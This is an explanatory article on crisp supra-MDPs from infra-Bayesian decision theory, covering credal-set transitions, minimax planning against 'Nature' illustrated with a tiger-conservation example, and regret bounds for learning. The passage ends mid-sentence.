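# Crisp supra-MDPs: decision processes whose transitions are sets of probability distributions

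## What is a crisp supra-MDP, and why give transitions as sets of distributions?

A crisp supra-MDP is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a long series of choices in a world it can only partly describe. It extends the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of repeated choice in reinforcement learning, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. In a crisp supra-MDP, they determine only a set of probability distributions over the next state. The agent assigns no probabilities to the distributions in this set and judges a way of acting by the highest expected loss they allow.

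The model comes from infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020. The model's main exposition is Brittany Gelb's *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* (17 September 2025), the fourth post in her sequence *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*.

### Realizability and its failure

Guarantees about learning agents usually assume realizability, meaning that one of the agent's initial hypotheses describes its environment exactly. A Bayesian agent, for example, assigns probabilities to its hypotheses and updates them as observations come in. The strongest guarantees for such agents need realizability, as Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*.

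Coin flips are an example of what can go wrong without it. Suppose an agent assumes that the flips are independent, with a fixed but unknown bias, and initially considers every bias equally likely. Its forecast then stays close to the frequency of heads so far. Now let the flips come in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on. At the end of each run, roughly two thirds of all flips so far have matched that run, so the agent gives a probability of about 2/3 to an outcome that does not occur at all in the next run. The agent repeats this mistake in every run, however much data it has, and takes longer to correct it each time.

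*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) argues that realizability is often unrealistic for an agent in the physical world, because an exact description of the world as an MDP would have astronomically many states and the world is far more computationally complex than the agent. Kosoy gave another reason in 2021 on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP. An agent that reasons about itself, or about others who are predicting it, would need a hypothesis at least as complex as the agent, and it has no room for one.

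An approximate hypothesis is sometimes enough. Some theorems give a guarantee with an error term that grows with the distance between the environment and the nearest hypothesis. But Appel and Kosoy object that these results typically need the approximation to be good in every state, whereas realistic approximations tend to be good only in particular regions.

Infra-Bayesianism allows a hypothesis to describe only part of the world. Kosoy's example on AXRP is a world made of an endless sequence of bits. A hypothesis might be that every even-numbered bit is zero, with the odd-numbered bits left open. This hypothesis can be true even if the odd bits follow a pattern too complex for any computer to produce. An agent that holds it can use what it knows about the even bits without having to predict the odd ones.

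### Markov decision processes and discounted loss

Gelb's running example, based on work by Chadès and colleagues on threatened species, is a small population of Sumatran tigers. The population is either extant or extinct, and a conservation group knows which. Each year the group either manages the population, with patrols against poachers, or does nothing and spends its money elsewhere.

If the group knew all the probabilities, this would be an ordinary MDP. Suppose extinction is permanent, and its probability within the year is 0.06 with management and 0.2 without it. The state "extant" and the action "manage" then give a single distribution over next year's state, with probability 0.06 for extinct and 0.94 for extant.

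An MDP also has a loss function, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each state and action, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which makes later losses count for less. A loss in year t, counting from zero, has weight γ^t. Gelb's *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) also scales the sum so that it never exceeds 1, which over infinitely many years means multiplying by 1 − γ. Suppose the loss is 1 in every year in which the tigers are extinct and 0 otherwise. If they are extinct from year 2 on, the total loss is γ², which is 0.81 when γ is 0.9 and 0.25 when γ is 0.5. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and in an MDP each policy has a single expected total loss.

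### Credal sets and worst-case expectation

In the tiger example, the 0.2 yearly risk of extinction without management is uncertain because it depends on how well the core subpopulations are connected. Connectivity is hard to measure and changes with factors such as the abundance of prey. In Gelb's example, the group's best estimate of the yearly risk is 0.2 if connectivity is 25% and 0.08 if it is 50%. The group is willing to assume that the true risk lies between these two values, but it has no basis for saying where. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, which means that the agent assigns no probabilities to the possible values.

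A credal set represents uncertainty about which probability distribution applies. It is a nonempty, closed, convex set of probability distributions, and □X denotes the collection of all credal sets over X. For the unmanaged tigers, the credal set contains every distribution that gives extinction a probability from 0.08 to 0.2, inclusive.

Convex means that the set contains every weighted average of its members. Adding these averages doesn't change the worst case, because the expected loss under an average of two distributions is the average of their expected losses, which cannot exceed the higher one. An agent that plans for the worst case therefore treats the pair {0.08, 0.2} and the interval [0.08, 0.2] alike. Closed means that the set includes its boundary. If the interval excluded only its endpoint 0.2, it would have no worst member, because for every member there would be a slightly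 worse one.

The worst-case expectation of a loss f over a credal set Ψ is the highest expected loss among the members:

E_Ψ[f] = max over μ in Ψ of E_μ[f].

If f is 1 when the unmanaged tigers die out within the year and 0 when they survive, its worst-case expectation is 0.2. A gambler who has bet on extinction loses 1 if the tigers survive. For the gambler, the worst distribution in the set is the one with an extinction risk of 0.08, so the worst-case expectation is 0.92. The two expectations would add up to 1 under any single distribution, but here they add up to 1.12 because which distribution is worst depends on what the agent stands to lose. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy describes this as an imagined adversary selecting a distribution from the set. Infra-Bayesian writers call this adversary Nature, or sometimes Murphy.

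Filan asked Kosoy in 2021 why an agent shouldn't just put a probability distribution over the interval and reason as a Bayesian. She answered that any such distribution averages out to a single one, which commits the agent to definite predictions about the things it wanted to leave open. If the conservation group treats every risk from 0.08 to 0.2 as equally likely, it predicts extinction in the first year with probability 0.14. If it also assumes the risk is the same every year, as is usual with such a prior, it will expect the record of past years to reveal the true figure, and a risk that changes with the prey can mislead it just as the runs misled the observer of the coin. Aryal and colleagues keep the two kinds of uncertainty separate in software, in an agent for problems without changing states. A "classical mixture" there averages hypotheses with weights, while a "Knightian mixture"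 has no weights and uses the worst case.

If the true risk is 0.08 every year, a group that cautiously plans for 0.2 may pay for patrols it doesn't need.

### The definition

A crisp supra-MDP is a list of six things, M = (S, s₀, A, T, L, γ):

- S, a set of states
- s₀, the initial state
- A, a set of actions
- T: S × A → □S, the transition infrakernel, which gives a credal set over next states for each state and action
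- L: S × A → [0, 1], the loss function
- γ in [0, 1), the discount factor

An ordinary MDP differs from a crisp supra-MDP only in the type of its transition function T, which is S × A → ΔS, where ΔS is the set of probability distributions over S. Every MDP is therefore a crisp supra-MDP in which each credal set has one member.

For the tigers, S is {extant, extinct}, s₀ is "extant", and A is {manage, do nothing}. T is as follows:

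| Current state | Action | Probability that the tigers are extinct next year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extant | Manage | 0.06 |
| Extant | Do nothing | anywhere in [0.08, 0.2] |
| Extinct | Either | 1 |

The table gives precise figures where the group trusts them and an interval where it does not. This lets the group express its uncertainty about connectivity without being vague about everything else.

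"Supra" refers to the supremum, the highest expected value over the distributions in the set, which is the worst case when the values are losses. When they are rewards, the worst case is the lowest expected value, the infimum, and the prefix becomes "infra". The two conventions are interchangeable because, if each loss L is replaced with the reward 1 − L, the policy with the lowest worst-case loss is also the policy with the highest worst-case reward.

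"Crisp" means that the sets contain only ordinary probability distributions. The full theory of infra-Bayesianism also has more general objects that carry extra terms. Kosoy explained on AXRP that she and Appel introduced these because plain convex sets have no satisfactory rule for updating. If an agent updates each distribution in its set after an observation, it may abandon the plan it judged best beforehand. A crisp agent can still choose its whole policy in advance and keep to it. Gelb covers the more general objects in a later post, *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* (2025).

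Set-valued transitions are older than infra-Bayesianism. *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities* (*Operations Research*, volume 42) constrains the probabilities for each state and action by a finite list of linear inequalities. MDPs with set-valued transitions are now usually called "robust MDPs", a term Appel and Kosoy also use. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) defines them by an "uncertainty set" of distributions for every action.

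### Copolicies: what Nature may do

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Nature's counterpart is a copolicy, a rule σ for choosing distributions. Given the history h of all actions and states so far, and the agent's new action a, the copolicy returns a distribution σ(h, a) over the next state. It must obey one constraint:

σ(h, a) ∈ T(s, a), where s is the last state in h (or s₀ if nothing has happened yet).

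The credal set on the right depends only on the current state and action, but the distribution picked from it, on the left, may depend on the whole history. One copolicy for the tigers sets the risk at 0.1 in every year without management. Another sets it at 0.08 in the first unmanaged year and at 0.2 in any unmanaged year that follows another, because poachers have noticed that the patrols have gone. Under the second copolicy, the same visible state and action can lead to different risks, so the environment is not Markovian, although the risk always stays within [0.08, 0.2].

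Gelb's definition allows this freedom because a coarse state such as "extant" leaves out things whose behavior can depend on the past. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a robot that cleans and cooks among people. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's movements and the objects it handles fairly well. People's behavior can only be narrowed down to a set of distributions, and it may depend in hard-to-predict ways on their earlier encounters with the robot. A model in which Nature had to pick one distribution for each state and action and keep it would therefore be wrong for such a household.

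In an ordinary MDP each credal set has one member, so Nature has no choice to make and there is exactly one copolicy. That is why an MDP describes a single environment, while a supra-MDP describes a whole family of them. (If the agent does not observe the state directly, Gelb adds a function that works out the state from the history of actions and observations.)

An environment satisfies a supra-MDP if it behaves like one of the copolicies, and the supra-MDP is then a true model of that environment. If a policy has an expected loss of at most 0.4 against every copolicy, then its expected loss is at most 0.4 in every environment that satisfies the model, including environments that the agent could never have described.

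One environment can have several true models. If the unmanaged risk is 0.1 every year, the tiger model is true, and so is a model that replaces [0.08, 0.2] with [0, 1]. The wider model can hardly be false about unmanaged tigers, but it provides no guarantee about them, since its worst case is extinction in the first year. If the true risk is 0.25, the tiger model is false and its guarantee no longer applies. Infra-Bayesianism therefore still needs a form of realizability, namely that at least one useful hypothesis is true of the environment. Appel and Kosoy describe this assumption as "much weaker and more realistic", which seems right, because a hypothesis can now be true without describing the environment completely.

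### Coarsening: small true models of large worlds

There is a systematic way in which a small supra-MDP can be true of a very large MDP. Take an MDP with too many states to handle, and let c be a map that sends each of its states to one of a smaller number of merged states. For a merged state u and an action a, collect the distributions T(s, a) of all the original states s that c sends to u. Fill in all their weighted averages, which gives the closed convex hull. Then, within each distribution, add up the probabilities of next states that c merges. In symbols, with c∗ for this last step,

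T̃(u, a) = c∗( closed convex hull of { T(s, a) : c(s) = u } ).

If the original MDP has finitely many states, each credal set is a polytope, a shape with finitely many corners, so its worst member is easy to find.

Suppose that the tigers' true MDP has three states: extinct, extant with 25% connectivity, and extant with 50% connectivity. Suppose further that connectivity changes from year to year, so that without management the probabilities are these:

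| From | To extinct | To extant, 25% | To extant, 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extant, 25% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Extant, 50% | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

Merging the two extant states reduces the first row to an extinction risk of 0.2 and the second to a risk of 0.08. The convex hull of these two risks is the interval [0.08, 0.2]. If the risk under management is 0.06 at both levels of connectivity, it stays exactly 0.06 after merging, and the result is Gelb's tiger model.

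Now follow the true MDP through the eyes of a group that sees only "extant" or "extinct". Let w be the probability, given everything the group has seen, that connectivity is at 25%. The risk in the coming unmanaged year is then

0.2w + 0.08(1 − w) = 0.08 + 0.12w,

which lies between 0.08 and 0.2 whatever w is. If the population starts at 50% connectivity, w is 0 and the first year's risk is 0.08. If the tigers survive that year, w rises to 0.32/0.92, or about 0.35, and the second year's risk is about 0.122. After another year of survival it is about 0.137. The visible state has been "extant" throughout and the action has been the same, but the risk has moved, because the history carries information about the hidden connectivity.

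The same argument works in general. Given any history of merged states and actions, the original MDP assigns some probability to each original state that the history allows. The distribution over the next merged state is the average of those states' distributions, weighted by these probabilities, so it belongs to the convex hull. The true MDP, seen through the merged states, is therefore a copolicy of the small model. The transition sets must be convex because the averages could otherwise fall outside them, and the copolicy must be able to depend on history because the weights change with it.

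A bound on a policy's loss, proved for the small model, therefore also holds in the large one, provided that the policy uses only the merged states to choose actions. If the loss depends on more than the merged state and the action, the small model must also use the highest loss among the states merged. For example, if an extant population with 25% connectivity carried a loss of 0.1 and one with 50% carried none, the state "extant" would need a loss of 0.1. With the average, 0.05, the small model could understate the true loss, and the bound would fail.

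The bound can be loose. In the three-state example, the probability of extinction over three years without management, starting at 50% connectivity, is about 0.30. The small model only guarantees that it is at most 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49, because it allows Nature to set the risk at 0.2 every year, which never happens under the true dynamics from that start. Merging more states saves more computation but tends to widen the credal sets and loosen the bound.

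An agent normally can't build its model by coarsening either, because coarsening starts from the full MDP, which the agent lacks. Coarsening does show that small true models of a large world exist. The agent still has to find a useful one among its hypotheses or, like the conservation group, estimate the intervals from what it knows of the field.

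## How is the best policy found when Nature picks the transitions?

If the agent knows the credal sets, planning in a crisp supra-MDP is about as easy as in an ordinary MDP. A policy can face infinitely many copolicies, so the agent can't find the policy's worst-case loss by trying them one at a time. Instead, it can treat the problem as a game against Nature and solve it step by step, working backward from the end.

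### The game against Nature

Each round of the game has three moves:

1. The agent sees the state s and chooses an action a.
2. Nature sees both and picks a distribution θ from T(s, a).
3. Chance draws the next state from θ.

The agent suffers the loss L(s, a) and Nature gains the same amount, which makes the game zero-sum. A policy is a strategy for the agent and a copolicy is a strategy for Nature. The minimax value is the lowest expected total loss that the agent can guarantee, and a policy that guarantees it is optimal.

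*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes the same game as one in which the players take turns, with the agent moving at a state s and Nature at a pair (s, a). This is a type of stochastic game, a class Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Players in such games normally see each other's past moves, but an agent in a supra-MDP sees only the state drawn from Nature's chosen distribution, not the distribution itself. This doesn't affect planning, because each player in the discounted game has an optimal strategy that ignores the past.

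### Working backwards from the last step

Suppose that the process ends after step N. At that step only the immediate loss matters, so the cost of being in state s is C(s, N) = min over a of L(s, a). The cost at an earlier step n is

C(s, n) = min over a in A of { L(s, a) + γ · max over θ in T(s, a) of E_θ[C(s′, n + 1)] }.

For each action, Nature picks the distribution with the highest expected future loss from the next state s′. The agent discounts that loss, adds the immediate loss, and takes the action with the lowest sum. Backward induction repeats this for every state, from step N back to step 0. The resulting policy depends only on the current state and the step number.

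Gelb's post omits L(s, a) and γ from this formula, which amounts to minimizing only the loss of the final step. In the tiger example, let the loss be 1 in any year in which the tigers are extinct, c in a year of management, and 0 in a year in which they are extant and the group does nothing. Consider the decision in the second-to-last year, without discounting. The group will do nothing in the last year, so the loss then is 0 if the tigers are extant and 1 if they are extinct. Under the post's formula, management is always the better choice, however large c is, because it
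 lowers the extinction risk from 0.2 to 0.06. Under the full formula, the loss is c + 0.06 with management and 0.2 without it, so management is better only if c is below 0.14.

The post also has Nature maximize only the next step's loss. This does no harm in the tiger example, since extinction is the worst outcome both next year and later. But suppose Nature can send the agent either to a state with a loss of 0.5 at first and none afterwards, or to one with a loss of 0.1 at first and 1 in every later step. If Nature considers only the next step, it picks the first state, and the agent underestimates its worst-case loss. Both problems seem to be slips in the exposition, because the post's proofs use the full discounted loss.

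### Why polytopes make each step easy

The only step added to an ordinary MDP is the maximization over θ. A supra-MDP is called polytopic if every credal set is a polytope. The expected cost is linear in θ, and a linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, so in a polytopic supra-MDP only finitely many distributions need to be checked. For the unmanaged tigers there are two, with extinction risks of 0.08 and 0.2.

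A polytope in many dimensions can have too many corners to list, but if linear inequalities describe it, linear programming finds the maximum without listing them. The sets don't have to be polytopes. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, used sets with curved boundaries. Each set contains all distributions within a certain Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another) of an estimate. Their algorithm has the same worst-case complexity as the ordinary recursion, so robustness comes "at practically no extra computing cost".

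### The tigers, solved

Let c be 0.4 and γ be 0.9. Over a finite horizon, backward induction gives a policy of managing the tigers until the last seven years and then doing nothing. Management lowers the worst-case risk by 0.14 in any year, but the loss it may prevent shrinks as the end approaches.

Without a final year, there is no last step to start from. Instead, the minimax values V(s) solve an equation in which V appears on both sides:

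V(s) = min over a of { (1 − γ)L(s, a) + γ · max over θ in T(s, a) of E_θ[V(s′)] }.

Because of the factor 1 − γ, V(extinct) is 1. If the group always manages, its loss v starting from "extant" satisfies

v = 0.1c + 0.9(0.06 + 0.94v), so v = (0.1c + 0.054)/0.154.

If it never manages, Nature sets the risk at 0.2 every year, and

v = 0.9(0.2 + 0.8v), so v = 0.18/0.28, or about 0.643.

The two losses are equal at c = 0.45, and management is optimal for any smaller c. At c = 0.4, the worst-case loss under management is 0.610. Skipping management in only the first year would raise it to 0.619.

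A planner who replaces the interval with its midpoint reaches the opposite decision. With a risk of 0.14, the expected loss from doing nothing is 0.558, which looks better than 0.610. The table gives the losses at c = 0.4 if the true risk without management is the same every year:

| True yearly risk without management | Loss from doing nothing | Loss from managing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.08 | 0.419 | 0.610 |
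| 0.14 | 0.558 | 0.610 |
| 0.20 | 0.643 | 0.610 |

The cautious group does 0.032 better in the worst case and 0.192 worse in the best case. Management is the better choice only if the constant risk is above about 0.174. The minimax rule doesn't account for this imbalance because it compares policies only by their worst cases. A group with good reason to think all the risks in the interval are equally likely would do better to use that information.

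In larger problems, a computer can solve the equation for V by value iteration, which starts with any guess, puts it into the right-hand side, and repeats with the result. Grand-Clément shows that each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9 and a first guess between 0 and 1, 44 rounds bring every value to within 0.01 of its correct value.

### Why the agent can ignore the past

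The tiger policy is stationary, meaning that the action depends only on the current state. One might expect an agent to need more than this, since Nature may use the whole history. Proposition 1 in Gelb's post, which she credits to Appel and Kosoy, rules that out:

*If S and A are finite, a crisp supra-MDP with discount factor γ has a stationary optimal policy.*

The proof starts by splitting the worst-case expectation at some step n. For a policy π, let W(π) be its highest expected total loss over all copolicies. Then

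W(π) = max over Nature's first n picks of E_h[ max over Nature's later picks of the expected total loss given h ],

where h is the history up to step n. Once h is known, the losses of the first n steps are fixed, and only the loss from the current state onward is still open.

If the agent instead follows π for n steps and then switches to a policy optimal for the state it has reached, the inner maximum falls or stays the same for every history h. The average over histories therefore cannot rise, whatever Nature did in the first n steps, so switching never increases the worst-case loss. The agent needs to know only the current state to switch, because the credal sets Nature will use from then on don't depend on how the agent got there.

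The last part of the proof repeats the switch. For each state s, fix one optimal policy π_s that starts from s. The agent begins with the policy for s₀ and, after each step, switches to the policy for the state it has reached. In the limit, this gives a stationary policy that takes the first action of π_s in each state s. If the agent stops after n switches, it agrees with the limit policy on steps 0 to n, and all later steps together have a weight of only γ^(n+1). The two worst-case losses therefore differ by at most γ^(n+1), which vanishes as n grows. Since no switch increases the worst-case loss, the limit policy is optimal.

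Grand-Clément reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. Suppose Nature had to choose one distribution for each state and action, announce them, and keep them forever. The agent would then face an ordinary MDP, for which a stationary policy is enough. A duality theorem shows that the agent does no better in this game than in one where it must first commit to a stationary policy and Nature then responds. A policy that uses the history therefore can't improve on the best stationary one.

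Nature doesn't benefit from using the history either. Against a fixed stationary policy, Nature faces an ordinary MDP whose states are the pairs (s, a) and whose actions are the distributions in T(s, a), so it also has a stationary best reply. In the tiger example, poachers who watch the patrols and adapt can do no more harm than poachers who pose a constant risk of 0.2.

### Rectangularity

Splitting the expectation at step n is valid only if Nature can choose again after every history. For a case where it can't, suppose a gambler loses 1 if two flips of a coin come up different. The coin's probability of heads is the same for both flips, either 0.25 or 0.75, but the gambler doesn't know which. In either case, the probability of two different results is 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375.

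Now suppose Nature sees the first flip and then chooses the bias again before the second. After heads it picks 0.25, after tails it picks 0.75, and the second flip differs from the first with probability 0.75. If Nature can change the bias but can't see the first flip, the highest probability it can achieve is 0.625. The split formula gives 0.75 because it takes a separate maximum after each outcome of the first flip. This is wrong for a coin with a fixed bias, because the two maxima need different biases.

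The error can change decisions. Suppose the gambler may cancel the bet after the first flip for a sure loss of 0.5. If the gambler chooses a plan in advance and the bias is fixed, the best plan is never to cancel, and its worst-case loss is 0.375. But after either result of the first flip, one of the two biases gives a loss with probability 0.75. A gambler who considers only the worst case from that point on will cancel, and will therefore always lose 0.5. This updating problem led Kosoy and Appel to their more general objects.

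Rectangularity, which Shapiro (2014) traces to Epstein and Schneider, is the property that permits the split. Here it means that Nature's choice for one state and action does not restrict its choice for any other. A crisp supra-MDP has this property by definition, because it assigns each pair (s, a) its own credal set.

However, a supra-MDP can't express some things that an agent may know, such as that the coin's bias stays the same from flip to flip. A supra-MDP that allows any bias from 0.25 to 0.75 at each flip is still a true model of the coin, but its worst-case loss for the gambler is 0.75, twice the correct figure.

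Giving each action its own credal set also removes any links between actions. In an example from Grand-Clément, one of two actions leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, and Nature decides which is which. If Nature has to decide before the agent acts, an agent that chooses at random reaches the good state half the time. With separate sets, Nature can make both actions lead to the bad state, so the agent has no guaranteed chance of reaching the good one.

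Dropping rectangularity makes planning much harder. For general sets of transition probabilities, even computing the worst case of one given stationary policy is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. Grand-Clément's proof encodes the problem of finding a round trip that visits every node of a network exactly once. The best policy may also have to remember the past. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) proved in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* that step-by-step methods work for all reward functions only if the sets are rectangular, either in the sense used here or in a weaker one that allows links between actions in the same state.

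When rewards do not depend on the next state, as with the loss L(s, a), some non-rectangular sets can still be solved step by step. But Grand-Clément and colleagues show that one can always replace such a set with a rectangular one that gives every policy the same worst case. So in these cases a planner does not benefit from knowing that the coin's bias is fixed.

### What is old and what is new

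Almost all of this work predates infra-Bayesianism. Satia and Lave's *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities* (1973) treats the problem as a game and gives an algorithm that improves a policy step by step against the worst case. White and Eldeib's *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities* (1994) covers what Gelb calls the polytopic case. The tiger model uses an interval of probabilities, so it is an instance of the model in *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (2000), which describes such models as efficiently solvable.

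The general theory followed soon after. In *Robust dynamic programming*, a technical report that became a journal article in 2005, Iyengar (2002) attached a set of distributions to each state and action. He proved that under rectangularity the main results on ordinary MDPs carry over, for finite and infinite horizons. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) developed the same approach in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. They did so because estimates of transition probabilities are often far from accurate, not because of any concern with realizability.

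Proposition 1 was therefore already known as a result about planning. Grand-Clément's version also lets Nature use the whole history, and it doesn't need the sets to be convex. Appel and Kosoy add a proof in the language of infra-Bayesianism, where the worst-case expectation ranges over distributions on entire histories.

The sets also serve a different purpose. Nilim and El Ghaoui use them to represent errors in estimating an MDP, whereas in infra-Bayesianism a supra-MDP is a hypothesis about a world that need not be an MDP with those states.

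Aryal and colleagues distinguish the two fields more sharply, writing that robust MDPs typically keep an environment model that does not depend on the agent's policy, whereas their own agent uses the more general objects of infra-Bayesianism and its update rule. That fairly describes the full theory, but it doesn't separate robust MDPs from crisp supra-MDPs, which use only ordinary distributions and whose credal sets do not depend on the policy either. An agent that already knows those sets faces the same planning problem in both.

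## How fast can an agent learn a supra-MDP that it does not know?

An agent that does not know its credal sets can't simply estimate them from data. If Nature has set the risk for unmanaged tigers at 0.1 in every year so far, the agent can't tell from the records that Nature could also choose 0.2. Exploring first and planning afterwards doesn't work either, because Nature may change its behavior after the exploration ends. Even so, an agent can learn to do almost as well as if it had known the sets from the start, and the best known bounds on the total reward it loses by having to learn grow with the square root of the number of attempts.

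Most research on learning robust MDPs studies an easier problem. As Appel and Kosoy describe it, the agent trains in a simulator, which is an ordinary MDP, and must then do well in every environment close to the simulator. Each credal set is a ball around the simulator's distribution. This suits a robot that trains in software, but it requires an accurate simulator and so reintroduces the assumption of realizability for the simulator. Appel and Kosoy's agent learns from the real environment. They cite one earlier paper in which the agent also does this, by Lim, Xu and Mannor (2013), but there each credal set is either a single distribution or a set that the agent already knows.

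### Episodes and regret

The agent plays K episodes of H steps each, with A actions and S possible states at each step. Every episode starts afresh, so a mistake costs at most one episode, but Nature may remember everything from earlier episodes. Appel and Kosoy use rewards, so the benchmark is the maximin value V(M), the highest expected reward per episode that a policy can guarantee under the supra-MDP M. The agent's regret against M is

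Reg(M, K) = max over environments that satisfy M of { K · V(M) − expected total reward over K episodes }.

If the regret grows more slowly than K, the average shortfall per episode goes to zero. For example, a regret of 10√K means an average shortfall of 1 per episode after 100 episodes and 0.01 after a million.

### Why not compare with the best policy in hindsight?

Research on learning against an adversary usually uses a more demanding benchmark, the fixed policy that would have earned the most against what the adversary did. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* that no agent can be guaranteed to learn efficiently to match this benchmark in a two-player game where it sees only the rewards and the resulting states, not its opponent's moves.

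The proof uses a combination lock. At each of H steps, the agent is in a state labeled 0 or 1 and presses one of two buttons. A secret string of H bits determines which button is right for each label. Only an agent that presses the right button every time gets the high reward at the end. The opponent redraws the labels along the correct path at random in every episode, so the agent can't tell from them whether it has already pressed a wrong button. It has to find the one correct combination among 2^H by trying them.

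In hindsight, a single fixed policy opens the lock in every episode. Any learner's regret against that policy is, in the worst case, at least of order

min(√(2^H · K), K).

With H = 30, this grows in proportion to K for roughly the first billion episodes. More computing power doesn't help, because the agent lacks information.

When regret is measured against the maximin value, even random guessing has almost no regret on the same lock. The opponent could change the secret string in every episode, and then no policy would succeed with a probability above 2^−H. The maximin value is therefore barely above the low reward.

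### Is the maximin value too pessimistic?

One objection to this worst-case benchmark is that an agent could have low regret and still do badly in a world that is not hostile.

Appel and Kosoy reply that their algorithm has low regret against all the true models in its class at once. Suppose the conservation group looks after a new tiger population each year, and the true extinction risk without management is always 0.08. An extinction counts as a loss of 1 and patrols add 0.05, so management has an expected loss of 0.11. The model with the interval [0.08, 0.2] is true and guarantees an expected loss of at most 0.11. The model with the single value 0.08 is also true, and it lowers that guarantee to 0.08. An agent with low regret against both models must bring its average loss down to about 0.08, without being told which models are true. In general, its average reward approaches or exceeds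 the highest maximin value among the true models in its class.

Appel and Kosoy's class for episodic learning contains every supra-MDP with the given states and actions, subject to a limit on total reward, so it includes ordinary MDPs. If the environment is one of these, the agent eventually does about as well as that MDP's optimal policy.

This reply is limited because low regret doesn't require the agent to find a pattern unless its class includes models that can express it. Suppose the risk is 0.08 in odd years and 0.2 in even years. Any true model that doesn't distinguish odd from even years must allow both values, so the best guaranteed loss is again 0.11. A group that noticed the pattern would manage only in even years and lose 0.095 on average.

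### A first bound, of order K^(2/3)

Tian and colleagues also gave the first algorithm whose regret against the maximin value grows more slowly than K. For each state, it keeps an optimistic estimate of the value and runs a separate bandit algorithm. (A bandit problem is a repeated choice in a single state, in which the agent sees only the outcome of the action it took.) After each step, the bandit algorithm receives the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. This approach avoids estimating transition probabilities, which would be infeasible without seeing the opponent's moves.

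Since the opponent may change its behavior, old observations can mislead, so the algorithm gives more weight to recent ones. A parameter G, at least 1, controls how fast it forgets. With rewards between 0 and 1 at every step, and leaving out constants, logarithms and a term that does not grow with K, the regret is at most

√(G · H⁵SAK) + HK/G.

The algorithm that Tian and colleagues started from uses G = 1, which makes the second term proportional to K and the bound useless. A larger G makes the agent forget faster, which shrinks the second term but enlarges the first, because the agent learns from less data. The two terms are equal at G = (K/SA)^(1/3)/H, and each is then H²(SA)^(1/3)K^(2/3). This choice of G is allowed once K is at least H³SA.

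The algorithm takes little compute, and its regret does not depend on how many moves the opponent has. The second property is essential for supra-MDPs, where the opponent is Nature and may have an enormous number of moves.

### Appel and Kosoy's bound, of order √K

Appel and Kosoy improved the dependence on K. They assume that Nature can always keep the expected reward for the rest of the episode to at most 1. Their regret bound is then H√(S³AK), up to constant and logarithmic factors.

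One approach treats each episode as a single decision. The agent chooses a policy for the whole episode, then observes the resulting sequence of states, actions and rewards. Before each episode, an estimator predicts this sequence for every possible policy, and a second procedure uses the predictions to choose the policy.

A good policy earns a high reward or yields information that rules out wrong models. The decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021 for ordinary models, measures how well an agent can combine the two. It is the regret the agent can still incur under the best choice of policy when the true model is so close to its current prediction that it could hardly distinguish them from observations.

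For credal sets, "close" needs a new definition. A prediction of 0.1 for the tigers' risk fits the model [0.08, 0.2] perfectly, although a point and an interval are different things. Appel and Kosoy therefore use an asymmetric distance from a set Ψ to a set Φ:

D(Ψ → Φ) = max over μ in Ψ of min over ν in Φ of D(μ, ν).

It is zero whenever Ψ lies inside Φ. D is the Hellinger distance, whose square is half the sum of (√μ(x) − √ν(x))² over all outcomes x. A predicted risk of 0.3 has a squared distance of about 0.007 from the tiger model, because the nearest risk in the model's interval is 0.2.

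The original coefficient counts a model fully if its squared distance from the prediction is at most ε² and ignores it otherwise. With credal sets, this left Appel and Kosoy with no guarantee for the ignored models. Their "fuzzy" version lets a more distant model count in part. For instance, a model at squared distance 2ε² can count half.

The agent predicts with an estimator that works like a prediction market. In the basic version, for a finite class of models, each model has a bettor with some initial wealth, and the market's odds are the prediction. A bettor whose model is true makes money on average whenever the odds lie outside its credal set. But the algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes, and no bettor can end up with more than that total. With N models, the total squared distance between the predictions and a true model is therefore at most ln(2N/δ)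 with probability 1 − δ. For 1,000 models and δ = 0.01, that is about 12, however many rounds the agent plays.

A market that is accurate in this sense can still overestimate rewards. Suppose a true model guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 from some action, the action always yields 0.8, and the market keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is consistent with the model, but the agent always receives less than predicted. Appel and Kosoy add a pessimistic bettor, who profits when the market overestimates rewards and so keeps the total overestimate small as well.

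**Reducing the class.** The class of all supra-MDPs is too large for one bettor per model. But the agent can replace any supra-MDP M with a much vaguer one. Take an optimal policy for M. For each step and state, keep only the action this policy recommends and one inequality:

expected (reward now + guaranteed value of the next state) ≥ guaranteed value of this state.

The halfspace model gives each action in the best plan a halfspace, which is the set of distributions that satisfy one linear inequality, and allows all other actions to have any consequences. Its sets contain those of M, so if M is true, the halfspace model is true too. The two models also have the same maximin value, so low regret against the halfspace model is low regret against M. If the best plan is to manage the tigers in a given year, the agent never has to learn what would have happened that year without patrols.

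**The rate.** Let β be the bound on the estimator's total squared distance from a true model, α the bound on its total overestimate of reward, and δ the probability that either bound fails. Appel and Kosoy prove that

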